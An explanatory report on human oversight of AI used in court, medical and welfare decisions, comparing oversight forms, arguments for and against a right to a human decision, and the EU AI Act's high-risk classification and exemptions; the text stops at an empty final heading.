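# Human Oversight of AI in Court, Medical and Welfare Decisions

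## Three kinds of public decision and the forms oversight takes

Human oversight of AI means the arrangements by which people monitor, question, correct or stop an AI system. Courts, health services and benefit agencies all use software in decisions about people's liberty, health or income, but they oversee it differently. An English judge has to approve every piece of AI output used in judicial work. A hospital may have one doctor check each image that a scan-reading tool has marked, while someone else tracks the tool's error rate over months. A benefit agency may send out a decision that no official has read.

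### Rules, learned models and generative AI

Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote in advance. For instance, if an applicant's income is above a threshold, the program reduces the payment by a fixed share of the excess. Anyone who has the rules can trace a result back through them.

Developers build a learned model from past examples, such as brain scans with known diagnoses, rather than from a list of instructions. A machine-learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit the examples reasonably well. The model then produces a score, a category or a prediction for each new case. Some learned models are readable (a decision tree is a branching series of tests), but many modern ones are opaque even to experts. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions,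 describes this opacity as an obstacle to oversight.

Generative AI also learns from data, but it produces new content, such as text, images or computer code. The large language models behind chatbots learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's official advice to judges in England and Wales, warns that a chatbot's answer is the combination of words the model predicts to be most likely, which may not be the most accurate, and that it may include cases and quotations that do not exist.

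The law often treats all of these alike, because many of the relevant rules depend on whether a person really took the decision and how it affects the person subject to it. An applicant who is refused a benefit is equally short of money whether a ten-line formula or a neural network produced the refusal, and an official who signs without reading has not checked the decision in either case. The EDPS covers automated decision-making "whether AI-based or not". One of its examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used no machine learning. From 2016 to 2019, it raised debts against welfare recipients by matching tax-office income data with what they had reported. The main exception is the EU AI Act, which applies only to systems that meet its own definition of AI.

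### A claim, a scan and a benefit application

Suppose a builder sues a homeowner over an unpaid invoice, and the homeowner replies that the work was defective. Both sides file statements and documents. The judge reads them, hears the witnesses, decides whose account to believe, applies contract law and gives judgment with reasons.

Lawyers can use software in this case before the judge opens the file. In disputes with very many documents, they mark a batch as relevant and a machine-learning system searches the rest for similar ones. Judges in England and Wales have piloted AI for summarising and transcribing material, redacting documents and building chronologies, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (2026). The use of AI for legal research is less settled. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advises judges against using AI tools to find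 new information that they cannot verify independently, while the Ministry of Justice plans to try AI for legal research in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases, as reported in Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases* (2026). Software could also produce a score, such as a forecast of how the claim will end or, in a criminal court, of whether a defendant will offend again.

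The next stage is drafting the judgment. In 2023 Sir Colin Birss, now the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, had ChatGPT write part of a judgment. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports his explanation that he gave it a task he was about to do himself and whose answer he already knew. The last stage is the final decision. In England, under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), AI may support judicial decision-making but not replace it. Singapore's Chief Justice, Sundaresh Menon, divides a judge's work along similar lines into acquiring information, analysing it or proposing an outcome, and formulating the reasons, in a speech covered by the Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment*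 (2026).

In the medical case, a patient arrives at an emergency department after a fall. A clinician orders a CT scan of the head, a radiologist looks for bleeding and writes a report, and the clinician chooses between surgery, medication and observation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses such a scan as its worked example. Its hypothetical tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and the radiologist or emergency clinician interprets the marked images. Other software could retrieve the patient's earlier scans, summarise the notes or draft the report.

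Some tools also propose treatments. IBM built Watson for Oncology to recommend cancer therapies based on a patient's records. In a few areas of medicine, the software acts by itself. An automated insulin system, for example, adjusts the dose without a doctor approving each change.

The third case is an application for an income-tested benefit. The applicant reports her earnings, her rent and who lives in her household. The agency confirms who she is, compares her figures with tax records, applies the formula in the regulations and sends a letter stating the amount awarded or refusing the application. Months later it may check again and demand money back.

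Software can do nearly every step here, and much of it can be rule-based. A program can retrieve the tax data and compare it with the form. A model can score the application for its likelihood of error or fraud and flag it for further investigation, without deciding the case. Scores can also affect what help someone gets. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories by age, education, work history and similar factors, and each category carried a different level of support. Software can also draft the letter. Because the amount is often simple arithmetic once the facts are known, software can handle a case from form to payment, including the final decision, if nothing looks unusual. The EDPS suggests that such a system should pass a case to an official when, for example, the income records contradict the declared income or the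 applicant has a hardship that no document shows.

### What sets the three apart

The table compares the sample cases on features that affect how much a human has to do. It describes typical cases, and cases within each field vary widely.

| Feature | Judge ruling on a claim | Clinician choosing a treatment | Agency deciding a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check the answer afterwards? | Seldom. An appeal court can find a mistake of law, but later events rarely show which witness was right. | Often for a diagnosis, through later scans, tests or the patient's course. Less often for the choice of treatment. | Mostly, for income and arithmetic. Much less for questions such as whether someone is fit to work. |
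| How fast and how fully can an error be undone? | Slowly, through appeal. Money can come back; time in custody cannot. | Within minutes if a colleague notices in time. Some harm is permanent. | The agency can pay arrears, but not reverse a debt spiral or an eviction in the meantime. |
| Number of cases | Comparatively few, with hours or days for each | Many, often with minutes for each | Very many, and one faulty rule affects all of them at once |
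| Room for discretion | Wide on evidence and often on remedy | Wide professional judgment, within clinical standards and the patient's consent | Narrow for fixed cash benefits, wider for care needs and hardship |
| Does the state act against the person? | Not in a private claim, though it enforces the result. Yes in a criminal case. | Normally no; compulsory treatment is the exception. | Yes, when it refuses, cuts or reclaims money |
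| Who is personally answerable? | The judge who gives the ruling | The treating clinician, alongside the hospital | Usually the agency, seldom a named official |

Discretion in the table means a decision-maker's legal freedom to choose between outcomes or weigh circumstances that the rules do not settle. It is closely related to whether anyone can check the answer. A radiology department can review last year's scans and count the bleeds its tool missed, but nobody can similarly count the witnesses a court wrongly disbelieved. Where a task has no clear right answer, the EDPS recommends giving the human reviewer criteria for a good decision, since there is nothing else to measure the output against.

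### Decision support, automated decisions and override

Decision support is software output that a human considers before making a decision. An automated decision is one that affects a person and is produced by software without meaningful human involvement. "Meaningful" is the hardest part of this definition. Here it means review by a person with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result.

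A signature at the bottom is therefore not enough to distinguish decision support from an automated decision. The CT tool is decision support when a radiologist studies the images and is free to disagree. If the hospital gave her a few seconds per scan and expected her to click "accept", the same tool, with the same code, would be producing something close to automated decisions. Wagner calls this in-between state "quasi-automation", a term the EDPS has adopted. The EDPS illustrates the problem with HART, a tool that police in Durham, in north-east England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the rating. Legislators and courts have drawn the line between decision support and automated decisions in different places.

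Override is the power of a responsible person to replace the system's output in a case with their own judgment. A radiologist uses it when she deletes "no haemorrhage" from an AI-drafted report and writes in the bleed she can see. This corrects one patient's report but leaves the tool running for the next patient. The power can also exist only on paper. The Polish employment advisers had the authority to change a jobseeker's category, but some local managers discouraged them from using it or forbade them to.

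### Approving cases, monitoring outputs, controlling the system

Forms of human oversight differ in how closely people are involved in individual cases. In the closest form, a person approves each output before it takes effect. In a less close form, outputs take effect automatically while someone monitors them and steps in when something looks wrong. People can also control the system as a whole by deciding whether to use it and for what, testing it beforehand, tracking its results over time, and retraining, restricting or withdrawing it.

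*Define Human Oversight Points*, practical guidance from AI Forum in New Zealand, calls approval of each decision "human-in-the-loop", real-time monitoring "human-on-the-loop", and shaping the use of a system over time "human-in-command". Writers use these labels inconsistently, so the plain descriptions are safer. For example, *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates "human-in-command" with a clinical trial researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the AI's recommendations, which looks a lot like case-by-case approval.

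People can oversee the same tool at different distances from the individual case. In the radiology example of Gaube and colleagues, the radiologist corrects a single patient's report. Clinical safety officers look across many patients for patterns in false alarms and missed bleeds, and for drift, the gradual change in a model's performance after its introduction. If the pattern is bad enough, the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor, and a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. One person may have several of these roles. For example, a radiologist who overrides an output and also reports it upwards oversees the case and, in a small way, the system.

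The English courts combine approval of individual AI outputs with central oversight of the tools. Legal Cheek reported that the October 2026 statement requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output in judicial work. A central steering group under the lead AI judge oversees which tools the judiciary may develop, pilot or deploy. HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs the courts, also undertakes in *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026) to test, review and monitor every AI tool before and after its introduction.

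Approving each case takes time, and Kandikatla and Radeljić note that the delay can be a problem in a medical emergency. In a benefit agency, the problem is more often that there are too many cases to approve each one. The EDPS describes the usual solution, in which officials review a representative sample of decisions. They can do this at almost any scale, and it may reveal a fault that no single file would show. But they review a decision only after it has taken effect, when the claimant's rent may already be overdue, and sampling provides no human review for claimants whose files aren't selected.

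## Principles for deciding when AI may take part

When a benefit agency reviews only a sample of its automated decisions, no official looks at most claimants' files. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the official is needed for, such as catching errors, weighing unusual circumstances or taking responsibility for the result. Judges, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed different tests for deciding when AI may take part, and applying them to the same task sometimes leads to different conclusions.

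### The harm an error would do

Most people start from the stakes, wanting more human involvement the worse an error would be and the harder it would be to undo. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, Satterthwaite (2025), the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, applies this view to criminal justice. She recommends that states never base a prosecution or detention on predictive analytics. She also warns against judging the stakes by the sum in dispute, since someone with a "small" claim may depend heavily on the money.

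High stakes are a reason to want fewer errors, but they don't settle whether a human or a machine makes fewer. If a tool misses fewer brain bleeds than a tired doctor does, the seriousness of a missed bleed is a reason to use the tool. Waiting for a human also does harm. About a third of the world's prisoners are in pretrial detention, and Satterthwaite describes a Nigerian group, Citizens' Gavel, that is trying to use AI to draft legal opinions for prosecutors, so that release takes days rather than months.

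Reversibility is probably the more useful half of the test. Letting software make the first decision does little harm if an official can correct a wrong award the following week, but no one can undo a month spent in jail. Sometimes slowing a process by involving a human is valuable in itself. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) gives the example of armed drones, where keeping a person in the process might limit the number of strikes.

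### Accuracy that someone can measure

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks machine decisions are plausible where there are many cases and past data is good enough to make predictions. This includes welfare determinations, bail and some sentencing, but excludes much of what civil and criminal trials decide. The test is attractive because an agency can check whether its tool works.

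Developers measure what is in the data, which may not be what anyone cares about. Huq notes the complaint that criminal risk scores lack a good measure of a person's propensity to violence. Police records contain arrests, which are a poor substitute. Studies of bail tools also show that developers cannot equalise all the common measures of false alarms across groups at once, so someone has to choose which inequality to accept.

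The problem is most acute when AI predicts individuals' futures. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) coined the term "predictive optimization" for decision-making systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to a person or what the person will do. One example is COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They argue that such systems share flaws that are hard to fix technically and that negate the promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They would treat every use as illegitimate by default, until the developer shows how it avoids the flaws. In *AI cannot predict the future*, a post on AI as Normal Technology, they turn their seven critiques into 27 questions that campaigners or developers can ask about a system. For the 2024 version of the paper, they reviewed 387 reports, articles and other sources, and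 concluded that predictive optimization fails to meet its own standards.

Suppose a model correctly predicts that a defendant will miss his hearing. That doesn't settle what the court should do. If he has no way of getting there, a bus ticket may work better than detention. Detention also prevents the court from checking the forecast, because it never learns what he would have done if released. All four critics have since joined Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) in work on the gap between prediction and intervention.

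One objection is that judges also make predictions when they refuse bail, usually without a known error rate. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that machine-led decisions could cut the share of repeat offenders among those released from 20% to 10%. The objection is serious, but the critics' default would still allow a tool like this if the developer could meet the burden of proof. The developer would also have to account for the people the tool would detain who would never have offended.

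The critique also applies to fewer systems than its title might suggest. A program that checks a scan for a bleed assesses the patient's present condition, and one that calculates a pension from known earnings predicts nothing. A fraud score for a benefit claimant is harder to classify, because it estimates a present fact but is often based on how similar people behaved.

### How much the rules leave open

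Sir Geoffrey Vos gave a series of speeches on AI between 2024 and 2026 as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. In *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, Vos (2024) arranged decisions on a spectrum. At one end are broadly mechanical decisions, such as the amount of a pension, a benefit or damages for an injury. At the other end are "peculiarly human" questions, including whether to take a child from its parents or switch off life support. Legal advice and ordinary judgments fall somewhere between.

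Discretion explains much of this ordering. Vos (2025) points out in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* that many legal questions, such as what sentence to impose, have no single right answer. Huq adds the technical reason that developers of a supervised model, which learns from labelled examples, have to specify its goal completely, while public law often has several unranked goals. Some statutes make discretion the legal dividing line for the same reason.

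Yet human decision-makers also differ most from one another where they have discretion. Huq treats the US federal sentencing guidelines as a simple algorithm that courts ran by hand. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines non-binding in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq doubts that judges were responding to real differences between offenders.

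Satterthwaite reports that AI tools in China monitor judges' decisions and give judges an incentive to conform to the model's output. A court that makes its sentences consistent in this way gives up some of the independence that makes judges valuable, and the sentences may all be wrong in the same way.

Decisions that seem mechanical can also require judgment. Vos cites French academics who recommend considering algorithms for personal injury compensation, and he regards the calculation as largely algorithmic once the machine has all the recent cases. But someone still has to decide how badly the claimant is hurt and whether she will work again. On the most human questions, Vos said in 2024 that most people would find machine decisions inconceivable, but by 2025 he accepted that some might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a custody dispute.

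### Whether a person is owed a human decision

So far, the reason for involving a human has been to get a better result. A stronger claim is that people are owed a human decision even when a machine would do just as well. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a version of this right. It restricts decisions made solely by automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects.

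Huq tests the claim on the hard case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was unable to get federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it, so it seems that she was owed a human review.

Huq argues against a right to a human decision. The law tolerates some errors even in criminal trials, he says, so the question is whether the system was flawed, and adding a human reviewer can introduce more mistakes than it removes. He also doubts that dignity requires a human decision-maker. A claimant may prefer a machine to a hurried official who might dislike her, or to having her failings aired in front of a powerful stranger. He rejects the claim that only humans treat people as individuals, since officials generalise and a program can consider individual facts. He also argues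 that nobody has a right to mercy. He would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a tool that has sound training data, meets ordinary performance standards and respects due process, privacy and equality.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, endorses this in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. He thinks people stuck for years in an administrative queue may eventually demand machine decisions. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) also concludes that the right to a human decision has failed both to ensure accuracy and to protect dignity, but wants other legal mechanisms to foster human agency instead.

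Kaminski and Urban (2021) probably give the best reply to Huq in *The Right to Contest AI*. They want an individual right to challenge an AI decision in addition to oversight of the whole system. An audit might show that the background check is wrong for one applicant in a hundred, and the agency might fix it by next year, but Taylor needs housing now, and she knows something about her own case that the auditors don't. Huq answers that spending on single cases leaves less money for testing the tool. His point about budgets is fair, but he assumes that the testing happens, and he concedes that many of the tools governments were using were highly flawed.

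Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers have justified new human rights with moral claims, analysis of a problem and broad political support. Lawmakers could therefore create a right to a human decision because enough people want one, even if Huq is correct that nobody can derive it from first principles.

### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

People who lose a case usually want to know why, and to hear it from whoever decided. On this basis, Singapore's Chief Justice Menon ranks the parts of judicial work described earlier. According to the Supreme Court of Singapore, he finds the case for AI strongest in acquiring information, accepts it with more reservations in analysing information or proposing outcomes, and finds it most limited in formulating a judge's reasons. He argues that AI cannot bear judicial responsibility or replicate the human encounter in a fair hearing.

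Huq objects that the state often acts without giving reasons. Police stop people on the street, and the US Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, usually without explanation. He also thinks software does come with reasons, which people supplied when they chose its data and target.

Those are reasons for having the tool, but an applicant wants reasons specific to her case. Huq was writing before ChatGPT, about systems that mainly classify and predict. Language models can now produce reasons for an individual case in seconds, which changes the problem but doesn't solve it. Vos mentions experiments in which machines gave equally compelling reasons for and against the same claim. If a model can do that, a well-argued decision is no longer much evidence that anyone reasoned their way to it.

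AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada that shows how human responsibility for a decision may become nominal. A tool would read the hearing transcript and documents in an unemployment benefit case and recommend a ruling. A human referee would sign the ruling if she agreed and revise it if she disagreed. The agency would investigate only the cases where she disagreed. The plan was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes, which is very little time to check a transcript.

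### Design before override

The Nevada plan supports another view, that choices made before anyone uses a tool matter more than the power to override it afterwards. Huq points out that people decide what a model predicts, which data it learns from and which features it uses, and that these choices affect every case. Menon similarly warns that a badly designed tool or workflow can make a sound use of AI unsafe.

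Satterthwaite gives the example of software that summarises evidence for a judge. If the summary omits or plays down an awkward fact, the judge may not consider it. She has full authority to reject the summary, but nothing prompts her to do so. Satterthwaite considers verification only a partial answer, because a judge who repeats the tool's work saves no time. Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, fears a "gradual drift" through standardised prompts, summaries and risk scores, as reported in The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*.

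Letting a person override the AI is a weak safeguard against omissions, because she can correct an error only if the screen, the file or the applicant gives her some reason to suspect one. Designers cannot foresee every case either, and good design would not necessarily have saved Catherine Taylor.

### Humans as they are

All of these tests can make AI look bad if it is compared with a patient, well-rested human who has read everything. Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, warns against holding AI to a different standard from humans, whose deficiencies we already accept. The comparison should also include delay. Vos (2025), in *What a difference a year makes*, says AI could assess injury damages in a couple of minutes, while a claimant might wait two years for a judge. In Brazil, where over 80 million cases are pending, Satterthwaite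 herself says many people consider the risks of AI-assisted adjudication a fair trade for faster decisions.

Preferring humans sometimes produces worse results. Huq recounts that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, dropped a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. Under community pressure, the city returned to relying on human judgment and found far fewer defective pipes.

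Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the general inference that because humans are flawed, machines will decide better. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations that comparisons between humans and machines leave out. This seems right for decisions about child custody but less persuasive for decisions about pipes. Satterthwaite adds, as a practical objection, that governments should also compare AI with simpler remedies that need little or no technology. For example, a court with a two-year queue might need more judges.

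The comparison also has to include how the human and the machine perform together under ordinary working pressure. Vos doubts that a judge who receives 1,000 machine recommendations will examine them all. If he is right, "AI-assisted" judging could become quasi-automation.

### Vos and Satterthwaite on judging

Satterthwaite starts from Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which guarantees a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. The UN committee that interprets the treaty allows no exception to this right, and Satterthwaite considers that the right requires access to a human judge. The judges she consulted agreed that AI must never replace a human in making final decisions. Some thought only a human could respect a defendant's dignity in finding guilt, and others said that AI cannot reason. A law article, *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka*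 ("The right to be judged by a human"), argues that Article 14 and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights imply the same requirement, and that states should make it explicit.

Vos agrees with much of this view, although people often take him for its opponent because he expects machines to decide many routine cases. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) says that government may use AI to set a pension, but that a final judicial decision is a person's last chance to challenge that pension. He also thinks an AI can probably never be an "independent and impartial tribunal" under Article 6. He argues that training dictates a machine's responses and that, although upbringing shapes judges too, machines cannot feel empathy or show mercy. Huq's point that it is odd to base a right on mercy, which nobody is entitled to, applies here. Vos admits that he can see both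 sides.

They differ on consent. By August 2026 Vos held that courts should not impose machine-made decisions on anyone who has not freely given informed consent, and that even decisions made with consent would need legislation. He sees no objection in principle to commercial parties choosing an AI arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association announced one in December 2025 for small construction disputes that need no hearing, with a human arbitrator reviewing its draft awards. According to the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия* ("AI claims, AI judge"), Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, has suggested that automated rulings may eventually be acceptable in low-value civil disputes, especially where the parties agree. Current English policy is stricter and does not allow AI to replace the judge.

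Satterthwaite argues that nobody with a small claim should have to forfeit human adjudication. Read literally, this still lets people choose a machine's ruling, but that choice may not be very free if the machine can rule today and a judge would take two years. Vos predicts that acceptance will "rapidly become automatic" because machines are quicker and cheaper. A company can wait for a judge, but an injured person without wages may not be able to, so the value of her consent depends partly on how well the state funds the courts.

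Vos's distinction between government and courts has a similar weakness. He is comfortable with automated pension decisions because a judge can correct them, but that helps only people who reach a judge. If a pensioner never appeals, the agency's decision is final. Satterthwaite cites a 2019 survey in which less than a third of people with a legal problem had sought advice about it.

### A pension, a scan and a witness

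The table applies the tests to three tasks. For the pension it assumes that the agency already has the right facts.

| Test | Calculating a pension | Reading a scan | Judging a witness's credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and reversibility | Arrears repair most errors, but not hardship in the meantime | A missed bleed can kill within hours | A wrong finding can decide the case, and appeal courts seldom disturb it |
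| Measurable accuracy | High: anyone can redo the sum | Fairly high, through later scans and the patient's course | Very low |
| Discretion | Little | Expert judgment on a question of fact | Wide |
| A human decision owed? | Vos: no, if a court can review it | Disputed; some patients will want one | Vos and Satterthwaite: yes, unless (for Vos) the parties consent |
| Reasons and responsibility | The formula gives the reasons; the agency answers for them | The radiologist explains and signs | The judge must explain whom she believed |
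| Against humans alone | Faster, with fewer slips | Depends on the tool and the reader | Faster; accuracy unknown |

Nearly all the tests favour using software for the pension. They begin to conflict when the facts are in doubt, such as whether a claimant lives with a partner. Deciding that can take judgment, and if the answer is wrong, the payment will be wrong even though the arithmetic is right. The harm test can also give a different result for the whole population, because a mistake in the formula that is small for one pensioner affects all of them.

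The tests are most evenly divided over the scan. The severity of a missed bleed and the wish for someone to answer for it both favour having a radiologist check every image. But if the tool were more accurate alone than with a radiologist correcting it, accuracy would favour leaving her out, and so would severity, because fewer bleeds would be missed. A hospital can at least investigate this by comparing the tool, the radiologist and the two together on scans with known results.

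No court can run that experiment on witnesses. Huq offers a helpful analogy, though he uses it for a different purpose. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue now, but a friend who walks past and looks has a different kind of evidence. A model that scores a witness by how often similar people lie has only the owner's kind. Huq rightly notes that a machine can also have evidence about the individual case, and software that compares testimony with phone records could help a judge. Such software would still judge credibility poorly because it has nothing reliable to learn from. Past judgments record whom the judges believed, including some witnesses who were lying.

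## How the law separates assistance from decision

In the EU, a benefit agency's legal duties when it uses AI depend on two tests. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the duties depend on the system's purpose, and a human signature at the end doesn't change them. The test under data protection law is whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Tests of accuracy or discretion may help a government decide where AI is sensible, but they don't determine these duties.

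The tests often give different results. Suppose a program calculates a benefit by a fixed formula and sends out refusals that no official reviews. These are automated decisions, so data protection law restricts them. But the AI Act covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs, and a program that follows rules written by people probably falls outside it. If a machine-learning model instead flags claims for possible fraud and an experienced investigator examines every flagged claim, a human makes each decision, but the model is a high-risk system under the AI Act.

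### The purpose of the system

The AI Act places strict requirements on systems it classes as high-risk because of their intended purpose. Article 6 defines two kinds of high-risk system. The first is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law already requires an outside body to check, as it does for many medical devices. The second is a system with a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including public benefits and the courts. Providers (the bodies that develop or supply systems) and deployers (the bodies that use them) then have duties that include human oversight under Article 14, a fundamental rights assessment under Article 27 and an explanation for the person affected under Article 86.

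The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base a system's classification only on whether its intended purpose includes a listed use. Adding a human reviewer does not change that purpose, so it does not take the system out of the high-risk class. The Act requires human oversight of the systems in that class. This seems sensible given the problem of quasi-automation, because otherwise any agency could avoid the high-risk class by adding a person's signature.

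A provider defines a system's intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, as well as its terms of service. The European Commission would treat a general-purpose chatbot as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the listed uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the chatbot assessing benefit claims. An agency can also acquire a provider's duties by giving an ordinary chatbot a high-risk purpose.

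A regulator can apply a test based on purpose before anyone uses the system, without knowing how carefully officials will check the output. But a high-risk system gets the same classification whether the agency using it is careful or careless, so a regulator can learn little from the classification about how officials use the system afterwards.

### Benefits and courts on the list

Point 5(a) of Annex III to the European Union's AI Act covers systems that public authorities, or contractors acting for them, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim that support. Recital 58, in the Act's explanatory preamble, singles out people who apply for or receive such help because they typically depend on it and are in a weak position relative to the authority.

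Sickness benefit, pensions, unemployment benefit, social housing and healthcare services are all essential in this sense, but tax relief is not. According to the European Commission, a tool that evaluates eligibility is high-risk even if an official later grants or refuses the benefit. Ranking people also counts, so a tool that shares out a limited number of home-care hours is high-risk even when everyone on its list has already qualified, because their place on the list affects what they get. The entry does not cover a tool that only works out which office should handle an application.

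Point 8(a) covers systems that help a court or similar body to establish the facts and the law in a particular case and to apply the law to those facts. Although the Act joins these tasks with "and", the European Commission considers either one sufficient. A system does not have to recommend a result to be covered. Point 8(a) also covers arbitration and other out-of-court procedures whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. An AI arbitrator like the one the American Arbitration Association launched would therefore need to meet the high-risk requirements if it served the EU market.

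Point 8(a) does not cover administrative work such as anonymising judgments or allocating cases to judges by workload, though it might cover an allocation tool that also assessed whether the court had jurisdiction. Nor does it cover software that the parties' lawyers use, because lawyers do not act on the court's behalf. A court-appointed expert may act on the court's behalf, in which case a tool that helps write the expert's report could be high-risk. This distinction is a little odd, since an AI-written argument from a lawyer may influence a judge just as much. The best defence of it is probably that the other side can answer the lawyer.

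### Leaving the high-risk class

Some tools on the Annex III list do very little, so Article 6(3) exempts systems that meet at least one of four conditions. This exemption, known as the filter, applies to Annex III uses but not to products. The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of the general requirement that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

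A system can qualify for the exemption if it performs a narrow procedural task, which usually means changing the form or place of information without judging it. It can convert scanned letters to text, put documents in fixed folders or mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", because the label affects which documents an official reads.

A system may also improve the result of a completed human activity. Software can correct the style of a finished judgment or point out contradictions in it, but it may not materially change the result. The Commission would even exempt a tool that compares a judge's draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft has missed, if it doesn't suggest the answers.

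The condition on decision-making patterns covers tools that analyse past decisions. A benefit agency might use one to check whether its officers have decided similar cases alike. An officer may change an earlier decision as a result, but only after a proper review of the original evidence and the tool's output.

Finally, a system may do preparatory work that has very little effect on the assessment that follows. Examples include indexing a file and giving an officer references to the legislation and internal guidance that apply to a benefit. Recommending what to do in a particular case is not preparatory, no matter how many people review the recommendation.

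A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets a condition for exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, economic situation, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting claimants by age need not be profiling, but scoring them by how likely they are to commit fraud is. In a recruitment example from the European Commission, a tool that looks for deviations from past hiring decisions loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

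A provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a system into modules that look harmless on their own. A court tool for large numbers of near-identical claims might have one module that extracts the facts and groups the cases, another that finds similar past decisions and a third that proposes text for the judgment. The grouping module could be exempt if a court used it alone. In the combined tool it is part of a high-risk system, because the Commission assesses linked modules together when their joint output materially influences a decision. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another. A module can still be exempt if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the decision.

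The provider decides whether the filter applies. It must document its assessment before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act, can later reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Mondaq reports that the lawmakers who negotiated the 2026 amendment reinstated the duty to register exempt systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps registration but shortens the form. Providers must still name the condition they rely on, but no longer have to summarise their grounds in the database. Regulators can ask for the full assessment, while a claimants' organisation that wants to challenge an exemption will have less information to work from.

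### Similar tools with different results

The draft guidelines contain dozens of examples, many of which come in close pairs.

| Task | High-risk | Exempt or outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for a benefit officer | Answers legal questions about the claimant's case | Gives facts on file, such as the claimant's age |
| Checking applications | Flags possible fraud for a human to investigate | Flags incomplete forms so that applicants can finish them |
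| Preventive health screening | Checks who is eligible and invites them | Identifies people who need preventive care, without affecting their access to it |
| Case law for a judge | Chooses precedents by analysing the facts of the case | Searches by keyword or area of law |
| Claims arriving at a court | Recommends whether a claim is admissible | Sorts claims by type, such as contract or inheritance |
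| A judgment | Drafts the reasoning | Proofreads what the judge wrote |

Most of these pairs differ in whether the tool evaluates the individual case. With a keyword search, the judge still has to work out which precedents matter, while a tool that starts from the facts has already assessed what the case is about. For the same reason, a chatbot that points to the relevant regulations is exempt, but one that explains how they apply to a particular person is not, even though the officer remains responsible for the decision.

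Fraud flagging in benefits is the clearest case in which human review cannot change a system's risk class. When the system flags an application, a case handler decides whether there was any fraud. The European Commission still considers the system high-risk, because a flag determines who faces extra scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal. An honest claimant may wait weeks for money she needs before the handler clears her. Loan applicants get less protection here, because Annex III expressly excludes financial fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring but has no such exclusion for benefits.

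Exempting the factual chatbot is harder to defend, because a wrong age can deprive someone of a pension just as surely as a wrong legal answer can. The Commission accepts that the officer's decision depends on what the chatbot reports, but relies partly on the officer's duty to review that information. This is uncomfortably close to letting human involvement change the system's risk class. The Commission says a human role can help show that a task is narrow or preparatory, but a provider can't obtain the exemption simply by requiring a review. That distinction is workable for a fact like age, which the officer can check against a birth certificate, but it becomes much less convincing as the facts get more complicated.

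### What the human did

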